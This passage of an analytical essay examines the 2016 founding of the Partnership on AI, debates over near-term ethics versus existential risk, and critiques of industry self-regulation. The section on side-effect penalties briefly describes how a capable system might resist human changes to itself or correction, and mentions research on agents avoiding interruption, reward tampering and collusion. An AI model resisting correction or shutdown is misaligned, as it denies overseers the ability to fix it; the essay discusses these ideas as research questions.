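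Three of the six founding representatives had publicly dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, and two of them used the word "distraction". Rossi is an exception, since Conn listed her as a member of the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. Herbrich and Corrado do not seem to have taken a public position. The first premise holds for the most prominent founders if it means that they thought the public was paying too much attention to existential risk, but their statements do not support the stronger claim that they saw no value in long-term safety work.

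### Who controlled the agenda

The second premise is largely true of the launch. The New York Times reported that in early September 2016 a memorandum about the announcement was still circulating among the five companies, and that the organizers had not settled what the group would do or its name. When the tenets appeared four weeks later, no outsider had a vote. Horvitz and Suleyman, the interim co-chairs, were the two founders who called existential risk a distraction.

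The companies' control over the pillars is less clear, because the pillars probably date from after the board gained its independent members. Not everyone outside the companies wanted a longer view, either. On launch day, NPR spoke to Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which was going to have a seat at the Partnership. The story, which appears as KPBS's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), paraphrases him as hoping that the group would concentrate on practical problems of the present and near future and leave "distant doomsday scenarios" to ethicists.

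Kambhampati, who did not work for any of the founding companies, was concerned about discrimination by systems that learn from biased data. If some of the independent members shared this concern, the companies would not have needed to impose the agenda, and it could have come out the same way even with the companies in the minority.

### Tangible issues and the Stanford report

None of the founding documents refers to existential risk by name, which settles most of the third premise. The documents cannot show whether someone decided to leave it out.

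The account that most suggests this displacement is the New York Times article of 1 September 2016, which contrasted the "more tangible issues" the companies were discussing with the existential threat of science fiction. According to its opening, moviemakers had taught people to fear intelligent machines, but the bigger worry over the next decade or two was that robots would "take away our jobs or bump into us on the highway".

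This is close to the view that near-term ethics displaced existential risk. But the wording is that of a reporter who attributed the idea of an existential threat to science fiction and did not mention Bostrom or Russell. A founder may have put it this way in conversation, or the reporter may have wanted a familiar opening for a story about corporate ethics.

NPR's story comes closer to a founder's own account. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, hoped that the group would last for the long haul, but the reporter added that "its goals are indeed near-term". Here too, "near-term" is the reporter's word. It may describe the group's immediate tasks, since the next sentences are about an online forum for educational material, a plan due within weeks and an event to start the collaboration, although the line seems to agree with Kambhampati because it comes just after his remark about doomsday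 scenarios.

Only Peter Stone spoke openly of "a conscious decision" to leave out superhuman machines, and he was talking about a different project, the Stanford report on AI and life in 2030, which was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

The panel gave the subject some attention. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and Russell's 2019 article quotes its statement that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell complained that the panel gave no evidence for this. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panelists to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and suspected that the panelists were uniting to defend their field against what they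 saw as attacks.

He had been milder when the report appeared. In an email for a news article, which survives as gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, he agreed that there was no imminent threat but rejected the implied conclusion "that there is no long-term risk". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the panel might have been too hasty. Etzioni, who had helped write the report, said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

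Horvitz conceived and funded the study, sat on the seven-member standing committee that oversees it, and by December 2016 was also the Partnership's co-chair. His slides from that month, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), show that the panel was asked to consider the next fifteen years in a typical North American city. The panel would therefore have had little to say about superintelligence, whatever its members believed. In the same slides, Horvitz put the finding of "no cause for concern" under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", and he was evidently comfortable repeating the reassurance.

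The two projects were nonetheless separate. Stanford hosted the study, and Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* traces it to a 2009 gathering of AI scientists, years before the companies began their talks. Stone taught at the University of Texas, and the slides place only two of the 17 people on his panel at companies that founded the Partnership: Ece Kamar at Microsoft and Astro Teller at Google's X laboratory. The panel also treated loss of control far more briefly than Horvitz had proposed in 2014, so the decision cannot simply be attributed to Horvitz. Stone's remark shows that respected AI researchers were willing to exclude the subject deliberately and say so, but not that the Partnership's founders did the same.

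### Launch coverage and public fears

Several reporters thought the Partnership was meant to calm the public. The New York Times wrote on 28 September that the companies had united to ease public fears of machines "learning to think for themselves", and possibly the companies' own worries about regulation. The blog New Savanna copied the passage in *High tech partnership to ease public anxiety about computers and robots* (2016). AFP's *Tech titans join to study artificial intelligence* (2016) linked the launch to concerns that AI could "spin out of control". To Parloff, the group seemed aimed at least partly at "dispelling and defusing public concerns", which he sorted into rational fears, like job losses, and irrational "or at least premature" ones, like robots ruling the earth.

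Quartz was the most specific, listing three common fears that the group wanted to "head off": that AI would wipe out whole industries' jobs, concentrate wealth among those who control it, and "accidentally spawn super-intelligence that seeks world domination". Of the launch coverage, this came closest to the displacement view, because Quartz named superintelligence as something the founders wanted people to stop worrying about.

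None of these reporters quoted a founder describing the aim that way. The founders spoke of advancing public understanding, which may or may not mean the same thing. But Horvitz had written about public anxiety two years earlier in *Reflections and Framing*, his plan for the Stanford study. He asked how anxiety about loss of control might "lead to a slow down or shutdown of important AI research", and wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted" (Horvitz, 2014). He also thought delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about it.

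Readers who already suspect the founders will find those passages damning. But Horvitz went on to say that research could reduce anxiety either by showing that the feared outcome was infeasible or by finding ways to make it less likely. The second would be long-term safety work under another name, so a wish to calm the public does not by itself explain the silence about existential risk.

The same difficulty appears in Quartz's list of three fears. Two were about jobs and wealth, and the Partnership gave those a pillar. If the founders wanted to ease all three fears, public relations alone can't explain why they promised to study two and said nothing about the third. The obvious possible explanation is that they believed superintelligence was remote, so the argument again depends on its first premise.

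### Whether attention moved

The fourth premise is the hardest to show because it is about cause and effect outside the Partnership. It requires showing that attention to existential risk fell after September 2016, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, and that the Partnership was responsible. Fast and Horvitz's newspaper data end in mid-2016, too early to test this.

The founders' own complaints suggest that attention had not moved very far from existential risk. Horvitz protested in November 2017 that it was getting too much attention, which he would have had no reason to do if the Partnership had pushed it out of public discussion. Two months earlier, John Giannandrea, who was Google's head of AI but not one of the Partnership's founding representatives, told a conference that the leap to superhuman intelligence and its ethical problems was "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible"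 (Fortune, 2017). Etzioni's dispute with Dafoe and Russell also continued into November 2016. In his last reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He thought a White House report on AI had helped correct the media's misreading of Bostrom, and he did not mention the Partnership.

Funding and new institutions also suggest that near-term ethics did not displace work on existential risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Partnership among the signs that AI safety was becoming "more mainstream" in 2016. That year Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made AI safety a focus area and began to increase its giving considerably. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI also opened at Berkeley. In January 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) described funding for immediate and longer-term safety as "two growing pies that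 don't overlap very much". It also thought the two fields attracted different kinds of people, so neither took much talent from the other.

The institute works on long-term risk and had reasons to avoid conflict with researchers who study present harms. It was also responding to the opposite worry, that long-term safety might take people and money from near-term work. Still, if the two fields hardly compete, neither can easily displace the other. Long-term safety might have grown even faster with the Partnership's explicit support, but it is hard to see how anyone could test that.

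There were also other causes. In Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, the preference for near-term AI goes back decades. After early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and some avoided grander aims for fear of "losing our respectability", in the words of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. When Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings revived the subject, there was a backlash:

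- In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars".
- At a series of White House events on AI in 2016, many speakers urged people to concentrate on short-term concerns.
- Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that hand-wringing about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems" of today's AI, such as racism and sexism in algorithms.

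Crawford's article, published before the launch, matters most here. Like Suleyman, Crawford argued that concern about existential risk was a distraction, but she wanted to direct attention to discrimination by systems that companies were already selling. Near-term ethics was often awkward for industry, and its advocates had their own reasons for promoting it. If attention did shift to near-term ethics, they deserve a good part of the credit, and nobody has found a way to separate their influence from the Partnership's.

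The displacement view is more promising as an argument about legitimacy than as one about attention. A company facing questions about Musk's warnings could have cited the Partnership as proof that it took ethics seriously, even though the Partnership had promised nothing on the danger Musk described. This could have happened without any fall in funding or news coverage for existential risk. The argument is plausible, but supporting it would require examples of companies using the Partnership this way, and the launch coverage contains none.

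By the 2020s some critics were accusing the industry of the opposite maneuver. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, argues that tobacco companies spread doubt about known harms, while AI companies flood public debate with potential future ones. Each accusation could be right about its own decade. But a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can evidently talk about either the present or the far future, so commercial interest alone would not have led the founders to choose near-term ethics in 2016.

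## The view that near-term work and long-term safety shared common ground

On the common-ground view, Horvitz's position was roughly that existential risk was a distraction but that a few people should still study it. He thought loss of control deserved research and near-term problems deserved more, and he expected some of the same work to help with both. He had published most of this a year before the Partnership's launch.

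### What Dietterich and Horvitz proposed

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, addressed the computing profession as two of its senior figures. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Horvitz had held the same post. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". "More importantly", they went on, researchers should concentrate on near-term problems, and they named five:

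- Bugs: programming errors, and systems that misbehave in situations nobody foresaw.
- Cyberattacks: intruders who corrupt a system's training data or the preferences it works from.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice": a system that follows an instruction too literally. A car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph.
- Shared autonomy: confusion when control passes between machine and person, as when pilots take over from an autopilot without understanding what the plane is doing.
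- Socioeconomic effects: lost jobs, and a widening gap between economic output per person and median wages.

Near-term work and long-term safety share the problem of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a system follows instructions literally rather than as intended. Dietterich and Horvitz thought many stories about runaway superintelligence were "variations on this theme". Their remedy was a system that works out what people intend, stops to ask when necessary, and stays open to correction. Carmakers need systems with these abilities, and so would anyone building a machine more intelligent than its makers.

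They doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, because it seemed to conflict with known limits on how efficiently algorithms can learn and reason. But they also described how disaster could follow if somebody put an autonomous system in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesizing biological molecules without careful oversight. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

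Much of this list reappeared in the Partnership's pillars. Shared autonomy became part of the collaboration pillar, and socioeconomic effects became the labor pillar. The article's closing call for more work on AI in "safety-critical functions" anticipated the first pillar, on safety-critical AI. Bias also has a pillar, though it was not among the article's five problems. The pillars did not include Dietterich and Horvitz's other request, for "deeper study" of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control", with safety practices to follow if the risk proved significant. The common-ground view therefore explains the topics the Partnership adopted better than it explains this omission.

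Linn's write-up for Microsoft, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*, reported both halves of the argument fairly but changed the balance a little by adding, "Another risk to consider: Fear." Dietterich and Horvitz had asked only for an open, two-way conversation with the public.

### Horvitz's record from 2008 to 2017

Horvitz had been working on these questions since before Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the three subgroups of their 2008–09 panel. The first dealt with the pace of progress and fears about control. The second looked at shorter-term problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and cooperation between people and machines. The third considered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly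 mistake.

The subgroup on control was skeptical of both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. Its members still agreed that it would be valuable to find better ways of verifying what complex systems might do. Some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could judge how likely one was. The subgroup also recommended telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and refocusing attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

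That last recommendation is very close to what the displacement view alleges, but Horvitz co-wrote it seven years before the Partnership existed, which counts against that view. In 2009 the panelists were responding to novelists and futurists, and no company yet had to worry about someone like Musk. By the panelists' own account, AI scientists found the field's progress "somewhat disappointing". Horvitz's preference for near-term work looks like a long-held professional judgment that he brought to the Partnership. He seems to have brought some of the vocabulary too, since the panel looked for "rough edges" where AI touches society and the co-chairs' 2017 letter uses the same phrase.

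He continued to pursue the subject after the launch. In early 2017 he and the physicist Lawrence Krauss gathered some 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists in Arizona for a workshop on "adverse AI outcomes". Teams of attackers played out disasters and teams of defenders tried to stop them, TechCentral reported. Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided funding. The scenarios included global warfare, hacked self-driving cars and a stock-market manipulation devised by Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, which described the event in *AI: What could possibly go wrong?* (2017). None of these scenarios requires a machine more intelligent than people, so participants could take extreme harm seriously without settling any questions about superintelligence.

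In an editorial for the journal *Science* that July, Horvitz wrote mostly about nearer problems such as biased classifiers, surveillance and lost jobs. He also called for conversations to bridge the disagreement over superintelligence, and for work on it by engineers who understood software verification, security and fail-safe design. Toward the end he listed useful projects already under way, including the hundred-year study at Stanford and the Partnership, whose task he described as recommending best practices.

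This suggests that the pillar may be missing because Horvitz saw the Stanford study as the place for open questions about the long term and the Partnership as the place for advice that companies could use. If so, the arrangement had already run into trouble, because the first Stanford panel had dealt with superhuman machines in only a few lines. It also doesn't explain why the Partnership could not have mentioned the subject and referred readers to Stanford. Still, it helps explain his complaint a few months later that long-term questions were getting too much attention, since he could want specialists to study superintelligence and newspapers to discuss it less.

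### How people worried about long-term risk received the launch

People who worked on existential risk were warmer towards the Partnership than reporters such as Parloff, who suspected the founders of trying to defuse public fears. They would have had the most reason to object if the Partnership had been meant to draw attention away from existential risk. The Future of Life Institute headlined its report "The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe", although the launch goals did not mention safety. Bostrom expected AI to transform society "over the coming years and decades" and was glad of a forum where companies could discuss "what it means to be a responsible innovator".

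Speaking for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the Partnership "a tremendously positive step". He argued that research leaders at these companies were "among the best placed to think in a long-term manner" because they had unusual insight into where the field would be in ten years. This was a reason to hope that the companies would think about the long term, though the founders had not said that they would.

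Some of the praise came at the Partnership's request. Conn introduced Bostrom's comment by reporting that the Partnership had "reached out" to people in the field for feedback. Bostrom, like Rossi, sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, so the two sides already had ties. All these groups also had something to gain from good relations. The companies employed many of the best researchers and would build the systems in question, so an institute that attacked them on the first day could expect fewer invitations. Ó hÉigeartaigh ended by looking forward to "opportunities to collaborate".

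When the Future of Humanity Institute joined in May 2017, Bostrom likewise spoke of expanding its collaborations with industry on AI safety. The institute chose to work on the safety-critical pillar, which took more commitment than a supportive statement. It had already written papers with DeepMind on how to keep a learning system from avoiding or interfering with human interruption.

Those papers are better evidence for the common-ground view than the compliments are. A machine that resists being switched off is central to the argument about existential risk, and researchers at one of the Partnership's founding companies were working on that problem before the Partnership had a safety pillar. The compliments show only that well-known long-term researchers did not treat a near-term agenda as an attack on their own work, although some may have seen it as one and been too polite, or too hopeful,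 to say so.

### The same fault in a household robot and a far more capable system

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched the White House events of 2016 and noticed that speakers who dismissed long-term concerns then described research on control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for advanced systems. This puzzled her, so she brought together Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Baum for the conversation in Conn (2016), in *Transcript*.

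Baum (2016) made the general case that October, proposing three kinds of action that would serve both horizons. Researchers should aim to benefit society instead of building technology for its own sake. They should also do more technical work on safety. And governments should build closer links with AI experts, which was difficult while companies paid so much more than governments did. To illustrate the technical work, Baum paired a military drone that should kill terrorists but spare civilians with a superintelligent stock trader that should make money but not physically attack anyone. In both cases, the machine could, as a side effect, harm something its goal leaves out.

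Suppose, for example, that a robot has to carry a box across a room. Its designer awards 10 points for delivery and subtracts 1 for every second it takes. The straight path takes four seconds but knocks over a vase, and the way around takes six. Because the score doesn't account for the vase, the robot correctly calculates that the straight path earns 6 points and the way around earns 4, so it takes the straight path and breaks the vase.

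The designer could subtract 5 points for a broken vase. The straight path would then be worth 1 point, and the robot would go around. But the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered more general penalties, and found something wrong with each:

- Penalize any difference between the room's present state and its initial state, written d(sᵢ, s₀). The robot then tries to prevent all change, including changes that people make.
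- Penalize only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This needs a definition of "nothing", and a robot that suddenly goes limp while holding a heavy box is not harmless.
- Penalize the robot's ability to influence its surroundings, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control them. A button that cuts power to a million homes then counts for almost nothing, because the robot can only press it or not press it. The robot might also smash the vase now to remove its own option of smashing it later.

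(Researchers at the Partnership later built a test for side effects, called SafeLife.)

A system far more capable than the robot, given Baum's trading job and scored only on profit, could find many more ways to make a profit, including some that hurt people. Amodei told Baum that if a system "even more powerful than humans" had problems of this kind, this would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes.

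The penalty on all change could also lead either kind of system to resist changes made by people, with very different consequences. A household robot might keep putting the chairs back where they were, while a very capable system might stop people from changing anything, possibly including the system itself. An engineer who found a good general penalty for the robot would therefore have learned something useful about the same problem in more capable systems.

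The comparison weakens when something goes wrong. The robot's owner can sweep up the vase, adjust the score and try again. Amodei valued this "empirical feedback loop" highly. He was glad that somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he preferred problems he could test immediately, and he called his difference with people who worried about long-term risk "tactical". However, a system able to resist correction might not allow a second try, which would leave people without this feedback when they needed it most.

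Amodei also gave an example that concerns both safety and fairness. Google's photo software had labeled Black people as gorillas. He explained that much of its training data showed white people, so the software gave a confident wrong answer when it processed faces unlike those it had been trained on. A fairness specialist would probably start with how the training data came to be skewed and whom the label insulted, while Amodei started with the software's failure to detect that the faces differed from its training data. Both would want better data and more cautious software.

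The people involved seemed to recognize the overlap. By Amodei's account, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pleased people who worried about long-term risk as well as Etzioni, who did not share that worry and said the "right people" were "asking the right questions". Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, but Etzioni had no obvious reason to flatter him.

### Problems without a near-term version

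Dietterich and Horvitz asked for separate study of superintelligence and never suggested that near-term work, such as improving cars and autopilots, would solve every problem. An engineer in 2016 could observe a robot breaking a vase, but studying such accidents would not show whether an intelligence explosion, which no one could yet observe, was possible.

In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Both fields worked on opaque systems, poor benchmarks, weak governance, failures on unfamiliar data and ways for machines to learn what people value. Some problems appeared almost entirely in the safety papers, including agents that repeatedly improve themselves, tampering with reward signals, collusion between AI systems, and "mesa-optimization",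 in which a trained system develops a goal of its own that may differ from the one its designers intended.

A problem can be missing from the ethics papers and still apply to present-day systems. Unsafe exploration, which is on the same list, covers cases such as a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Self-improving agents are a better example of a problem that nobody could have tested on the systems of 2016.

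Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the papers themselves. The model placed 95.4 percent in the category with little engagement. Most of that may be ordinary specialization, since a paper on image recognition would not normally discuss extinction. But 59 papers engaged closely with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. About three in ten of these dealt with moral reasoning, roughly triple the share among the disengaged papers. None dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered. This fits poorly with the common-ground view, because Baum and Amodei had hoped that engineering would bring the two sides together, and the fields have instead met mostly over values and governance.

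Patterns of co-authorship are similar. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects, judging by keyword counts. The findings show that related problems have not been enough to make researchers work together, but they are weak evidence of what Horvitz could reasonably have expected in 2016, because they cover years after the founding.

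### Shared methods and separate priorities

People who agree completely on methods can still disagree about how much effort each problem deserves. Prunkl and Whittlestone traced researchers' priorities to deeper beliefs, some of them moral, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations and whether the worst off should come first. Someone who puts the worst off first will probably work on fairness whatever they think of superintelligence. Other beliefs are empirical, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist yet. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes an extreme position, that the possibility of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". Someone who believes that would value work on household robots mainly for what it teaches about later machines.

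Manufacturers and long-term researchers would stop work at different points. A manufacturer can stop once its robots break few enough vases to sell. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had dealt with many present-day problems through "ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules", and a company in a hurry will subtract 5 points from a robot's score for breaking a vase and ship the product. A long-term researcher wants a general solution, which the product no longer needs after the quick fix. Near-term work therefore serves long-term safety best when somebody pays for more of it than the product requires. The Partnership promised to study safety in particular applications, but it did not promise to go beyond what products required.

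Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division between the two camps a mistake and linked them in a way that does not rely on shared engineering. They advised people concerned with the long term to pay attention to the present, because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what happens much later. They thought near-term researchers could in turn learn from the other camp's forecasting. By this reasoning, rival companies that got used to agreeing on safety practices for cars and hospitals would have done something valuable for the long term, whatever the Partnership's pillars left out. This is probably the best case for the Partnership on the common-ground view, but it depends on the companies later extending the habit to more dangerous systems.

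*Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, proposes that the two camps borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a course of action while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The safety pillar's call for systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned" is a good candidate. Bostrom could support it because of his concerns about superintelligence, and Kambhampati, who wanted the group to leave doomsday to the ethicists, could support it because of biased data. It would be harder for the partners to agree on what to fund first, and the pillar included no guidance on that.

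## The view that the real issue was self-regulation

Bostrom and Kambhampati could both support the phrase "safe, trustworthy, and aligned" partly because it committed the companies to nothing specific. Critics who saw self-regulation as the real issue considered this lack of commitment the Partnership's main flaw. They asked who would decide what counted as harm and what would happen to a company that caused it, and they cared much less whether the harm came from a biased bail decision or a runaway superintelligence.

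### O'Neil's objection to the private talks

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made this objection before the Partnership had a name. On 3 September 2016, two days after the New York Times described the companies' talks, she published *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* on her blog, mathbabe. She was enraged by a sentence in the article that cited four unnamed sources for the companies' intention to ensure that AI research benefits people and does not hurt them. She objected that outsiders therefore could not know how these insiders thought about "who gets harmed and how you measure that", and she wanted "an open, public discussion". One of her readers replied with Adam Smith's remark that when people of the same trade meet, the conversation ends in "a conspiracy against the public".

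O'Neil did not complain that the talks left out existential risk, and her objection would have applied equally to private talks about superintelligence.

Part of her criticism no longer applied within a month, once the founders had given their names and published the tenets. Her question about measurement remained unanswered, because the founders undertook to promote technologies that "do no harm" but did not explain how anyone would tell whether a technology met that standard.

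The same New York Times article, by John Markoff, is the main source for the idea that the founders planned to police themselves to keep regulators away. No founder states that motive in the article, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* accurately described it as something Markoff "infers". Markoff also wrote that it was unclear how the self-policing would work.

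The two people Markoff quoted by name on regulation were more moderate. Peter Stone of the Stanford panel said there was "a right way and a wrong way" to regulate. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, accepted a role for government but said that policies often "lag the technologies". Stone's panel thought it would be misguided to regulate AI in general, because nobody can define it clearly and the risks differ between fields. That is a reasonable argument against a single law for all AI, but not against rules for cars or for software that courts use.

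The choice of the Global Network Initiative as a model suggests that the organizers wanted something less closed than O'Neil feared, though Markoff's source for this was also anonymous. Including outsiders does not give them the power to stop a company from doing something.

### A promise without a penalty

Reporters asked at the launch whether the group meant to govern the field. Statt reported in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, for The Verge, that Horvitz, Suleyman and the other representatives said it was in no way a regulatory body and could not police how the world develops AI. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said. The members would learn from one another, be open about where they were struggling, and set an example that they hoped the industry would follow.

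The tenet against uses of AI that violate human rights seemed to Statt to cover automated weapons and surveillance. But he could not see how the coalition would force a member to turn down a defense contract or stop building AI for the police.

The same difficulty applies to the pillars. Suppose a partner sells face-recognition software that misidentifies Black people more often than white people. The company could send an engineer to help write the Partnership's advice on correcting such errors, ignore the advice, and go on selling the software without breaking any rule. On this view, near-term ethics was underserved too, because naming fairness as a pillar did not bind any company, and a pillar on superintelligence would not have done so either.

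De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, notes that new partners also declared when they applied that they would promote accountability for putting the tenets into practice. To test how much difference such commitments had made, he searched the web for what 24 companies had done. All of them built their own AI and had published principles, joined the Partnership, or both.

Fourteen of the 24 had taken no visible steps to change how they governed AI internally, such as setting up an ethics board. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done much more, producing extensive training materials and free software for detecting bias and explaining a system's decisions. De Laat concluded that the charge of mere "ethics washing" did not apply to them. But none of the three had a standing council of outside advisers, and he could not find out whether their internal reviews had ever stopped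 a project.

Five companies were on his list only because they had joined the Partnership. He found some tools from Amazon and Facebook, but none from Apple, Affectiva or Health Catalyst. These companies may have done more than they published, and Google, Microsoft and IBM might have built their tools without the Partnership. Either way, outsiders could not check whether a partner was keeping its promise.

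Amnesty International, a partner for a time, made a similar complaint about the companies' own ethics projects. In *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019), it wrote that companies were not reporting how their ethics initiatives had stopped a technology or affected a contract. The exception it gave was Microsoft, which it said had turned down two facial-recognition contracts over human rights concerns.

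### Ochigame and the bail statement

Rodrigo Ochigame described the Partnership from the inside, having spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a partner organization, under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. Ochigame's 2019 article in The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, argues that industry-funded talk of "ethical AI" served a strategy of avoiding legally enforceable restrictions. In Ochigame's account, companies could accept either no regulation at all or mild rules that required technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, but they opposed any law that curbed or banned a product.

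Ochigame's main evidence about the Partnership concerns S.B. 10, a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of risk-assessment software. The software scores defendants to help decide who stays in jail before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill for the state's Judicial Council. The draft set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", including checks for biased data, training for users and evaluation after the software was in use.

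Ochigame and three colleagues thought nobody should deploy these tools. The software learns from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which partly reflect where the police look and whom they stop. Better sampling cannot fix that, because the records measure the wrong thing. The researchers feared that the Partnership, by listing requirements for good software, would present the problem as technical and make the tools more acceptable. One colleague wrote that the membership of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power in the Partnership.

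In response to criticism, the staff added a statement to the final version that many experts believed a court should never detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession".

In December 2018 the researchers urged Ito to quit the Partnership, and Ochigame proposed that academic and nonprofit members form a rival alliance. Ito kept the lab in the Partnership, but he privately agreed with some of the criticism. "They water down stuff we try to say," he wrote to David Siegel, a hedge-fund manager. Siegel had suggested a body for search and social media companies modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. That authority shows that self-regulation can be enforced, since it can fine brokers and bar them from the business, but the Partnership had no comparable power.

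Ochigame reports that Ito and Suleyman discussed in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. Ito had written beforehand that Suleyman meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive". If this account is accurate, Suleyman, one of the Partnership's two founding co-chairs, came to share some of the critics' disappointment.

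Ochigame's account is valuable because Ochigame took part in these events and quotes private messages, but it reflects what one participant chose to include, and neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment. The claim that nonprofits had no power at all is too strong, because the ACLU had a representative on the board and the Partnership later moved closer to Ochigame's position. By October 2020 it had opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). In a paper that year, it also argued against PATTERN, a racially biased tool that federal prisons were using to choose prisoners for early release.

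Ochigame had already suggested that such positions might be easy to take because none of the Partnership's major companies sold risk-assessment tools for pretrial decisions. Facial recognition was a much larger market, and all five original founders operated in it. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Its executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. Two technologies are too few to prove that commercial interest made the difference, but the contrast fits Ochigame's account.

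### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital-rights organization, already had doubts when it joined the Partnership in 2019. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms".

Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020, after about a year. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, Access Now gave several reasons:

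- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership.
- Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically.
- The members disagreed so deeply that what they produced together was of little use to Access Now. It wanted assessments of how each technology affects human rights, firm limits on use, and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.
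- More governments were open to such bans, so it could achieve more elsewhere.

The last two reasons concern Access Now's own priorities as much as the Partnership's failings. An organization that wants to ban a product is unlikely to succeed in a body that seeks consensus among its members when Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the product, are among them. The complaint about companies' attitudes is more damaging to the Partnership, because influence over companies was the main thing a voluntary body could offer.

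Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She noted that Facebook and Microsoft had joined a challenge to detect deepfakes, and said that work on fairness had influenced companies, but declined to name them. VentureBeat added that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. It was still hard for outsiders to see who had shaped a recommendation, four years after O'Neil complained about unnamed insiders.

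Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States. The timing suggests that public pressure influenced the companies more than the Partnership did, since the Partnership had not asked them to suspend sales.

### What defenders could answer

The Partnership's defenders could point out that half the board came from outside the companies. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), Lyons told a congressional subcommittee that partners would contribute to decisions but "never individually dictate" them. Each working group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit. These points are a fair answer to O'Neil's complaint about who decides, at least after 2017.

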